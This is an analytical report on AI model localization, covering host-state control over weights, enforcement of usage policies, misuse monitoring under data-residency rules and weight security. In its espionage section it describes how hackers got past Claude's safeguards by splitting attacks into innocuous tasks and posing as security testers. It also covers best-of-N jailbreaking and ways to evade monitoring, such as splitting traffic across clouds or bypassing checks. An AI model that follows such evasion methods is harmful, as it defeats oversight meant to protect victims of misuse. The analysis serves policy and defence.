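In May 2026, press reports described an Indian effort to host Anthropic's Mythos model domestically. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic had restricted access to it. A local copy would have let Indian banks and government agencies check their code without sending it abroad, but it would also have put the model's highly sensitive weights in an Indian data center.

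The Indian case is the least documented of these cases. No Indian law gave the government a clear power to require local hosting, so it could only negotiate. Even the data protection rule that could force some processing to take place in India does not take effect until May 2027.

Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few undisclosed Indian organizations could use a preview version of Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic could give them access without putting the model's weights in India.

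Anthropic chose which weights to send when it put Claude on Amazon's Indian servers. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* names Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, but not Mythos. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) notes in *Explained* that Anthropic rents the data center capacity from Amazon, another American company.

India's bargaining position may be changing. After the US order in June led Anthropic to shut off its two strongest models, Indians debated whether India should build its own. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) mentions proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to use open-weight models. Hosting Mythos in India would not by itself have prevented the shutdown, because Anthropic could still have switched off a copy it controlled.

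Anthropic has more to lose in India than it did in May. It has an office in Bengaluru, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) describes plans for a lab whose first projects could include government portals. These ties give Indian officials more ways to press for local hosting without a new law.

### OpenAI's plan with Tata

OpenAI's plan for India is better documented, because the company announced it. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would become the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of Tata Consultancy Services. It would start with 100 megawatts of capacity and could expand to a gigawatt. OpenAI aimed to run its most advanced models in India, partly for government customers and others with strict rules on where their data may go.

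Tata would own the buildings and OpenAI would be a tenant, but the announcement did not make clear who would control the servers. The arrangement would be developer-run local inference if OpenAI controls them, and closer to the local-operator arrangement in China if Tata's staff administer them.

The plan also goes further than OpenAI's current residency terms, which guarantee only storage in India. The "most advanced" commitment gets harder to keep as models improve, because OpenAI would have to keep sending its newest weights to India, including models that it or the US government may consider too sensitive to export.

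### Servers abroad as a defence in court

OpenAI had earlier used the location of its servers as a legal defence in India. In November 2024 the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, accusing it of training ChatGPT on ANI's articles without permission and of attributing made-up stories to the agency.

In a January 2025 filing, OpenAI argued that the court had no jurisdiction because the company had no office or permanent establishment in India and kept its training data on servers abroad. It also objected to a demand to delete ANI's material, saying that US law required it to preserve training data for lawsuits there.

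The court left the argument open at the outset, summoned OpenAI and listed four questions to decide. Three were about copyright: whether storing ANI's material for training infringed its rights, whether using it to answer users did so, and whether any of this counted as fair use. The fourth was whether Indian courts had jurisdiction, given that the servers were in the United States. Arul George Scaria, a law professor and one of two independent advisers the court appointed, argued that they did. The court heard arguments on all four questions during 2025 but had not ruled by the end of the year.

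The case for Indian jurisdiction over OpenAI is fairly strong even without local servers. ANI is based in New Delhi, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT to millions of Indians, some of whom pay for it. Italy's data protection authority reasoned similarly when DeepSeek claimed to be outside its jurisdiction.

Local hosting would weaken OpenAI's argument further, but more for some of ANI's complaints than for others. If OpenAI answers Indian users from a data center in India, it can hardly say that those answers come from abroad. It could still say that it copied and stored the articles in the United States during training, because moving the finished model would not change where that happened.

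The weights might become part of the dispute, because if a model has memorized an article, a copy of its weights in India might count as a copy of the article there. European judges disagreed on a closely related point in November 2025. A court in Munich held that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models were reproductions under copyright law. A High Court judge in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store the pictures it had learned from. The photo agency Getty Images had already dropped its training claim in that case because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

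Local servers also make a judgment easier to enforce. An Indian court can order OpenAI to change ChatGPT wherever it runs, but if OpenAI refuses, the court has little power to seize its property in Virginia. If OpenAI kept equipment in an Indian data center rented from a Tata company, the court could act against both the equipment and the Tata company. That would help a news agency with a valid copyright claim as much as a government trying to suppress criticism.

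### TikTok under American terms

The United States has made some of the most far-reaching demands on a foreign company's algorithm. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, and American officials feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. TikTok first offered local hosting as a solution. Under a plan called Project Texas, it moved American users' data to servers run by the American company Oracle, which would also inspect TikTok's software.

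The government decided this was not enough because ByteDance would still develop the recommendation system, the model that chooses which videos each person sees. Officials also argued that TikTok's roughly two billion lines of code were too many to inspect reliably. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

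The deal closed in January 2026. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over Americans' data, content moderation and app security. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% threshold at which the law could treat the business as foreign-controlled.

The terms of TikTok's U.S. joint venture cover more than data storage. The venture keeps the recommendation system in Oracle's American cloud, retrains it on American users' data, and tests and updates it. It also makes the final decision on which content breaks the rules. Under equivalent terms, an AI developer would hand its model's weights to a local company that could retrain the model and write its own usage policy.

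ByteDance kept TikTok's advertising and online shopping in the United States through TikTok's global business. A Chinese official said in September 2025 that the two governments had agreed on a licence for the algorithm, which suggests that ByteDance still owns the technology. China has restricted exports of recommendation technology since 2020, so the deal also needed the Chinese government's consent. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, worried that a licence would leave the American company dependent on ByteDance and open to Chinese influence.

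Other critics worried about American influence. Within days of the deal, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at an American data center. The complaints do not prove censorship, but users could not easily check whether it had occurred, just as they had been unable to check what ByteDance did before the deal.

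## Whether usage policies can be enforced against a host state

The TikTok deal gave an American company the final decision on which content breaks the rules. AI developers usually want to make that decision themselves, so they require customers to accept a usage policy. But a developer can enforce its policy only through the parts of the service it controls, and a government that is both customer and host state can deny the developer control of several of those parts.

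### How a developer enforces its policy

A police force might buy access to a chatbot to sort tips from the public, then start using it to list people who attend protests, which the developer's policy forbids. The developer has to detect this before it can warn the police, restrict or suspend their account, or withdraw the model.

| Step | What the developer must control | Arrangements that remove this control |
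|---|---|---|
| Detect | Logs, or automatic checks whose results it can see | Local operator; customer-held weights |
| Warn | Account records that identify the customer | Local operator; open-weight models |
| Restrict | Safety filters or the update channel | Local operator, unless it cooperates; customer-held weights |
| Suspend | The account system | Local operator; customer-held weights |
| Withdraw | The servers or the keys | Local operator; customer-held weights, unless sealed |

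A developer can still take all these steps when data must be stored locally, though a rule like India's on payment data can shorten the time the developer keeps its logs. The developer can also take them when it runs inference locally, but the host state can interfere. A court could order local staff to keep the service running, or the police could seize the servers.

When a local operator runs the model, it is much harder for the developer to enforce its usage policies against one user without affecting others. The police force's contract is with the operator, so the developer may not know that the police are using its model. The developer can complain to the operator and, if that fails, withhold updates or end the licence. But the old model would keep working without updates, and ending the licence would cut off hospitals and schools along with the police. The operator might also keep running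 its copy after the licence ends.

When customers hold the weights, the developer mostly has to rely on what it trained into the model. A model trained to refuse to list protesters will usually still refuse on a disconnected server, until someone with a readable copy retrains it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. Google has more power over its sealed version of Gemini, which shuts down if it loses contact with the company.

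### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft suspended some of its services to an Israeli military unit for breaking its terms. The case involved cloud storage as well as AI, but Microsoft had to take the same steps an AI developer would.

Microsoft (2025) said in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200, the country's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes and said it was in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass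 surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story reprinted in the Irish Examiner.

Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that nobody had opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The investigators used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. These findings supported parts of The Guardian's report. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions.

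Microsoft chose not to read these files because of a privacy promise that it could rewrite, but it had no way to inspect some other systems. In May it had said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. A developer whose model runs on a ministry's own hardware likewise cannot see how the model is used, because it has no connection to the machine.

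Microsoft also depended on outsiders to detect the breach. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from getting. Employees and investors were pressing the company to act. An AI developer could not count on similar help in a country where journalists and employees risk prison for leaking military secrets.

### What the customer did next

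The suspension came too late to affect the recordings. Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report, according to the Guardian story in the Irish Examiner. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, mentions press reports of a planned move to a competitor but does not confirm the move.

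Microsoft could not stop the surveillance by cutting off service to the unit. An AI developer would have the same problem if a suspended government could switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one. Suspension works better when the customer has no good substitute, but the customer still keeps whatever the model has already produced.

Microsoft kept the suspension narrow. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it was complying with the terms, and continued its own cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft could limit the suspension because it controlled the individual subscriptions. A developer that could only end a local operator's licence would have to cut off all of the operator's customers to stop one.

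The Jerusalem Post blamed the cutoff partly on the location of the data, writing that the military had negligently stored it outside Israel under a standard commercial contract that Microsoft could easily end. The contract probably mattered more than the location, since a cloud company can disable a subscription in any data center it runs. But if the servers had been in Israel, an Israeli court could have ordered Microsoft to keep them running.

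Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts. It is also reexamining how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign countries. Clearances can undermine enforcement, because an employee with one may be legally forbidden to tell headquarters what a government customer is doing.

### Project Nimbus

Israel's contract with Google and Amazon reportedly rules out such a suspension. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021, the companies provide cloud and AI services to Israeli government agencies, including the military, and built data centers in Israel. The contract is secret, but The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a reprint of an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, describes leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that include a final version of it.

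According to these documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or they change their policies. They would face legal action and heavy financial penalties for doing so. Israel may use any service for any purpose that does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or involve reselling the technology. The Israeli government noted in a memo that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract.

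Google and Amazon presumably still have the technical means to disable an Israeli account, but they reportedly gave up the right to do so in the Nimbus contract. Nimbus differs from Apple's arrangement in China, where a local company runs the service. A state with enough bargaining power can block enforcement by contract even if the foreign company still runs the machines.

The companies dispute this account, though neither has published the terms. Google said that it had been "very clear" about the terms of service and acceptable use policy governing Nimbus, and that nothing had changed, but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. It had earlier told The Intercept that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms and policy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*. Amazon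 said that it respects customers' privacy and has no "visibility into their workloads", which, if true, would make a breach hard for it to detect even if it were free to act on one.

Israel's Finance Ministry called the report's claims baseless, but also said that both companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests" and that the agreements were confidential. Google's statements and the leaked documents could both be accurate, because ministries may formally accept Google's terms while the main contract overrides them. The Intercept has reported that an "adjusted" set of policies governs Nimbus instead of Google's general cloud terms.

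The contract reportedly covers orders from other governments as well. If an American court made Google hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, Google would have to pay Israel 1,000 shekels within 24 hours. The amount would identify the country by its dialling prefix, which is +1 for the US. If Google could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000). Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that their demands might conflict with US law. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations, but neither answered questions about whether it had ever used the code.

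Google and Amazon won the contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept such conditions. If so, a company that insists on its right to suspend may lose the customer to one that does not. AI developers competing for government contracts face the same pressure.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel stores its Nimbus data at home but still runs most of its Nimbus AI work abroad. It argues that Israel needs a "sovereign cloud" that can run AI models locally, partly to avoid arbitrary decisions like Microsoft's. Local hosting would then be partly a way to escape a foreign company's usage policy.

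### What AI developers' contracts allow

AI developers' standard terms are closer to Microsoft's than to the reported terms of Nimbus. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, let it suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy, without having to convince a court first. Microsoft applies its code of conduct for AI services to governments as well as companies.

When a partner hosts the model, the partner often decides whether to enforce the usage policy. On Bedrock, the Amazon platform that offers Claude in India, Amazon runs the model and does not show customers' prompts to the developer. According to its documentation, Amazon may ask customers how they use a model and may suspend those who violate its own policy or the developer's. The developer therefore depends on Amazon to find and act on breaches. Amazon has commercial reasons to protect its relationship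 with a developer like Anthropic, but a state-owned local operator would have fewer reasons to suspend a ministry of the state that owns it.

Some developers make exceptions for governments. Since 2024, Anthropic has said it may adjust its restrictions to a government agency's mission and legal powers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Its example was foreign intelligence analysis. Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama models bans military use and espionage, but in November 2024 the company exempted American agencies and their contractors working on national security.

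Meta's rule did little to stop anyone else. Reuters reported the same month that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this was unauthorized, but it could not stop them by suspending an account or shutting down a server. It could terminate their licence, but that would have an effect only if the researchers complied or a Chinese court enforced the termination.

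Developers rarely publish their contracts with foreign governments, so it is unclear whether any state that hosts an American AI model has secured a ban on suspending service, like the one reported for Nimbus. Published policies are a poor guide, since Google's did not reveal the terms Israel had reportedly obtained.

### When the developer's influence is itself the risk

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave states a new argument for demanding local control. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from military systems. A federal appeals court upheld this decision 2–1 on 25 September.

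*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the court's reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the military could not keep using systems "trapped in amber". The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

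On this reasoning, a developer can be a security risk merely because it decides how its model behaves. The Pentagon reached that conclusion about Anthropic, an American company over which American courts and officials have a good deal of power. If the argument holds for the Pentagon, it is stronger for a defence ministry in Delhi or Paris, which has much less power over Anthropic and must also worry that Washington could order the company to change or withdraw the model.

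A ministry that ran Claude on its own servers could prevent a sudden cutoff, but it would still depend on Anthropic for new versions. To end that dependence, the ministry would have to retrain the model itself or choose one that a domestic company had built or adapted. Russia's AI law already requires "national" models to be built or adapted domestically.

The United States has applied similar reasoning to foreign engineers. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. A law signed in December 2025 bars engineers in China and other adversarial countries from this work. Congress considered foreign access to the servers too dangerous even though they belonged to an American company.

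The ruling interprets one American procurement law and does not bind other countries. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its contract. In August a California court had set aside a separate designation under a narrower law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". Both cases could be under appeal for years, but other governments can already adopt the majority's argument, even if American courts later reject it.

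### Should a state have to follow a company's rules?

Many governments would object to a foreign company enforcing rules against them. Voters in a democracy can remove their government but not the board of a company in San Francisco. The company may also be responding to its employees, investors or home government. In the California case, the US government complained that Anthropic's guardrails reflected the company's "private view of morality" and might endanger soldiers and civilians, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. According to another Lawfare article, the Pentagon's actions had serious legal problems, but Claude did raise some concerns about supplier reliability.

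The objection that a company governs a country by enforcing usage policies against its government is convincing when the company changes its rules without notice, hides restrictions inside a model, or suddenly cuts off a service that hospitals or emergency services depend on. It is weaker when the government knew the terms before it signed. A company that refuses to help with surveillance is not governing the country, and the government can hire another supplier or build its own system.

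Voters' control over a government also does little to protect people who have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, cannot vote in Israeli elections, and people in an authoritarian state cannot remove the officials who monitor them. For both groups, a foreign company's policy may be one of the few limits on surveillance, even if the company enforces it late and only after bad publicity.

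Both the Pentagon and Israel wanted the law, rather than a company's usage policy, to set the limit. The Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses", and Nimbus reportedly lets Israel do anything that Israeli law permits. But a state writes its own laws, so under a similar clause in China, a developer could not object to any censorship or surveillance that Chinese law allowed.

A state that mainly fears a sudden cutoff can negotiate a notice period, independent arbitration and time to move to another supplier, rather than take the more drastic step of taking over the model. The developer would still be free to stop serving the state eventually. But if the state held the weights, it could keep using the model even after an arbitrator found that the state had broken the terms.

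## What a developer can monitor when data stay in the country

Developers often detect misuse by comparing many prompts, sometimes from accounts in different countries. A rule that keeps prompts in one country can interfere with this, but developers can do some of the analysis in that country.

### How misuse monitoring works

The first check is usually an automatic classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. It estimates how likely each prompt and answer is to break the rules. If someone asks for ransomware, the service can refuse at once. The classifier needs readable text, but it can run next to the model and discard the text afterward. With local inference, it can run entirely in the host state and send the developer only a score or an alert.

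Checking one prompt at a time misses some of the most serious misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. State-sponsored espionage and data extortion may also be detectable only across many requests. Developers therefore keep logs for a few weeks and run automated checks across them. These checks can also run inside the country if the logs there contain enough of the related requests to reveal the pattern.

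Linking accounts is harder to confine to one country, because a suspended user may return under a new name and a group can split its work among accounts in several countries. Investigators look for shared payment cards, network addresses, working hours or unusual phrases. Much of this is account data rather than conversation, and residency contracts often allow it to leave the country. OpenAI, for example, may process account details and usage statistics outside the customer's region. A statute can be stricter than these contracts. Russia's Personal Data Law covers a customer's name and phone number as well as her prompts.

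A person may read what the software has flagged, because a request to probe a network for weaknesses can come from a thief or from the network's owner. If the reviewer works abroad, the text has to leave the country, even if only on a screen, and both the EU and China can treat that as an export. The developer can avoid this by using a reviewer in the host state.

### What residency contracts do to the logs

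A contract to store data in a particular country can weaken monitoring even where no law requires local storage. OpenAI requires API customers to get approval for special monitoring terms before it will store their data outside the United States. In most regions, including India, these customers choose between Zero Data Retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep prompts and answers out of the monitoring logs, except for some images and files in rare cases.

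When an Indian company builds a product on the API this way, OpenAI keeps no monitoring logs of the product's conversations that it could search later. OpenAI still checks requests automatically as they arrive. To investigate a severe risk, it can also withdraw the exemption for a particular customer and model, and then keep and read the content its classifiers flag.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required customers who use its most capable models to let it or its cloud partners keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these as the Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applies even to organizations that previously had zero retention, though eligible customers can still use the other Claude models without any retention.

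Many regulated companies could not accept this. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a compromise that the company had worked out with more than 100 of them. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs for signs of misuse and send alerts to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic planned to phase in the system from the autumn. In the meantime, it lets some customers use Fable with zero retention.

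OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related conversations that OpenAI's staff cannot read. When it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. A customer that wants to appeal can share the conversations.

Both systems work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. They work less well when the customer is the offender. A police force that used a model to track protesters, for example, would receive the alert about its own conduct. OpenAI would at least learn that its system had flagged something serious, and it could suspend the account. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts only to the customer.

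Microsoft makes the clearest promise about where human reviewers work. For the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, it stores flagged prompts and answers in the customer's chosen geography. If the customer deploys the model in the European Economic Area, the employees who review this material also work in that area.

Google Cloud stores suspicious prompts in the customer's region for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts customers with a Master Agreement, a contract that large organizations often negotiate. The customers most able to do harm may therefore be among those it logs least.

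The table gives the terms as of early December 2026. Microsoft last changed its page in October 2025, and Google last changed its contract for advanced models in July 2026.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure, models sold directly | AWS's *Data retention*, for Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency covers | Storage in ten regions; inference in the US, Europe and the Emirates | Storage in the US only; inference in the US or anywhere | Storage in the chosen region; inference too, unless the customer uses a global endpoint | Storage in the chosen geography; inference too, unless the customer picks a wider deployment | The chosen region, unless the customer allows inference in other regions, where the logs then stay |
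| Content logs | 30 days; usually none with storage outside the US | 30 days for Mythos and Fable; eligible customers can have none for other models | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts to most Google models; up to 30 days for the most advanced models | Samples of flagged content; no period given | Up to 30 days for Fable; none for some older models |
| Human reviewers | OpenAI staff; no country specified | Approved reviewers; no country specified | Google staff; no country specified | Microsoft staff, in the EEA for deployments there | Amazon staff; no country specified |
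| Main exemptions | Zero Data Retention; Modified Abuse Monitoring | Temporary zero retention for some Fable customers | Master Agreements, for Google's own models; zero retention if another developer approves it | Modified monitoring, with no stored logs or human review | Zero retention for eligible customers |
| What an outside developer sees | Not applicable | Not applicable | Possibly some Claude content | Nothing, if OpenAI supplied the model | Nothing |

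These documents describe how the companies designed their systems but give no figures for how much misuse the systems catch or miss, so nobody can calculate from them how much more misuse goes undetected under a given exemption. Microsoft does acknowledge that detection "may be less accurate" when nobody reviews the results.

### One model on three clouds

When another company's cloud offers a developer's model, the developer may see everything about how the model is used or nothing, depending on the contract between the two companies. Claude, for example, is available on all three big American clouds, on different terms.

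In June 2026, customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. Amazon had not shared this content with model developers for earlier models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German practitioner who called the change a "deal breaker".

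Amazon has since stopped the sharing. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its own staff now do the human review that Anthropic requires for Fable, and Anthropic does not receive the content. The Claude models that Amazon offers from its Indian data centers do not require human review.

Anthropic itself runs Claude on Microsoft's cloud. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's reviewers. As of July, customers could keep inference within the United States but not within Europe. Some customers used a Swedish address for the service, but their requests could still go to servers anywhere. One consultant's client, a large Dutch bank, refused to use Claude this way. A European customer thus has less control over where its data go than it would with OpenAI's models on the same cloud, but Anthropic has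 a better chance of noticing misuse.

Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but Anthropic says the retained data stay in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools search the data without moving them. Google mentions investigative tools that it and the models' developers deploy, which is consistent with this explanation.

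An attacker could split an attack equally across three clouds. Amazon would see only the part sent through its cloud, and Anthropic would not see that part at all. A local operator in a host state would divide monitoring further.

### An espionage campaign and its traces

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to break into organizations' computers, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

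The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims.

The table lists the traces Anthropic described and what would probably have happened to each under a localization rule. The middle column assumes the developer still runs the service but cannot take conversations out of the country.

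| Trace | Logs confined to one country | Logs held by a local operator |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of requests, often several a second | Kept, if usage counts may leave | Lost, unless the operator reports usage |
| Large amounts of data going in and little text coming out | Kept, if usage counts may leave | Lost, unless the operator reports usage |
| Small tasks that together made up an attack | Kept, if the developer can search the logs locally | Lost, unless the operator runs the checks and reports the results |
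| False claims to be testing clients' defences | Kept for local reviewers | Lost, unless the operator reviews and reports them |
| Links between accounts | Lost for accounts in other countries, unless identifiers may leave | Lost, unless the operator shares identifiers |
| Names of the targets | Kept locally, but the developer may be unable to warn victims abroad | Lost, unless the operator passes them on |

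When data stay in the country, the number of requests and the amount of data sent are the two traces a developer is most likely to still see, but they are also the weakest evidence of misuse. A company that lets AI agents rewrite its software overnight will send thousands of requests and large amounts of data, as a hacker might. To tell the two apart, a person or an automated system has to examine what the requests were for.

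### Misuse by the host state

A developer may find misuse in its local logs and still be unable to tell anyone outside the country. China's state secrets law can prevent a subsidiary from telling its own head office about an offender, because it forbids sending secrets abroad without permission. If a security agency used a chatbot to plan an operation, officials could treat the agency's prompts as secret, and an employee who sent them to the head office in San Francisco would risk prison. China's separate ban on giving stored data to foreign police does not by itself prevent a subsidiary from reporting to its head office.

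People have probably already used an American chatbot to do work for Chinese security services. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, whose users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services live reports about protests in Western countries. OpenAI could read their prompts because they reached its servers. If a Chinese company had run the model, the logs would have been in China, and the company would have had little reason to report a customer that worked for the state.

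An alert may reveal sensitive information even without any of the conversation. For example, an alert that a ministry's account has triggered a severe warning about surveillance may reveal exactly what the ministry wants to hide.

Governments also have good reasons to keep these data from foreign developers. A detective who uses a chatbot to sort evidence in a murder case should not have to show that evidence to a foreign company's employees, especially if a foreign government could order them to hand it over. But the same rule protects an official who uses a chatbot to spy on journalists, and the developer cannot tell the two uses apart without seeing the data.

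### Local reviewers, summaries and shared indicators

A developer could employ reviewers in the host state, as Microsoft does in Europe. OpenAI (2026) announced new offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru, where such a team could in principle work. Local reviewers can read the conversations without exporting them, and they know the language and the politics. They would not see any part of a campaign that ran through accounts in other countries. They also live under the host state's laws, so officials could order them to ignore a state agency's account, or could threaten them, as Russian agents threatened Google's top executive in Moscow.

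Automated summaries, such as the alerts from Private Safety Processing, do not depend on the courage of local staff, but the software finds only what its designers thought to look for. Somebody usually has to read examples of a new attack method before anyone can write a check for it, and a category and a severity score do not provide those examples. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

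A local operator could also defeat the checks by sending only part of its traffic through them. Special hardware can prove to the developer which program a machine is running, but not that the program receives every prompt.

Text fingerprints might help a developer link accounts across borders. For one version of Gemini with looser limits on cybersecurity work, Google Cloud turns logs into anonymized "shingles", a term that normally means short, overlapping pieces of text. A developer could in theory compare such pieces from several countries without exporting whole conversations. This would catch an attacker who reused prompts, but probably not one who translated or reworded them.

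Security companies have long exchanged indicators, such as the network addresses and malicious files that a group of hackers uses. An AI developer that discovered a campaign in one country could send these to its teams elsewhere and to its competitors, usually without revealing any prompts. Hackers change their addresses often, so indicators go out of date quickly. Developers do not always publish indicators, and some security researchers criticized Anthropic's November 2025 report for leaving them out. Indicators from abroad also would not help detect an agency that uses only the model hosted in its own country, because it leaves no traces elsewhere.

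## Whether model weights can be protected in another state's territory

If a localization rule requires local inference, the developer has to keep its model weights in a building that the host state can enter. Encryption and special hardware make theft much harder there, but chip makers do not promise that their products will withstand someone who can take the machine apart. A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights, whereas it can still suspend an abusive customer it overlooked at first.

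### Why the host state is an unusual adversary

A host state has options beyond those of most hackers, who work from a distance and try not to be noticed. Its police can enter the data center with a warrant, its regulators can require inspections, and its courts can order employees to cooperate and tell nobody. Officials can also keep a seized machine for months while specialists study it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are familiar hacking techniques, but the list also includes bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. Most of the analysis assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that companies would find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations on their own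 soil.

Friendly states have such powers too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or alter operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always suit American interests. An official may have a legitimate reason to ask for access. For example, a court hearing a copyright case might order an inspection of the weights to check whether the model had memorized the claimant's articles, and an inspector could leave with a copy.

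Host states also have reasons not to steal model weights. Foreign companies would hesitate to bring another model to a country that had stolen one, and the developer's home state might retaliate. In 2024 RAND knew of one or two leaks of a leading model, and no host state was involved. Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers, and a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral the following year. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, as a developer would have to do if a local operator ran its model.

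### RAND's security levels

RAND's report introduced a scale of five security levels (SL), which much of the later work on protecting weights has adopted. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers; keys in a management system |
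| SL3 | Crime syndicates and malicious insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; searches for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formally verified hardware |

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, who disagreed most about the top two security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5, the highest level, was not yet possible.

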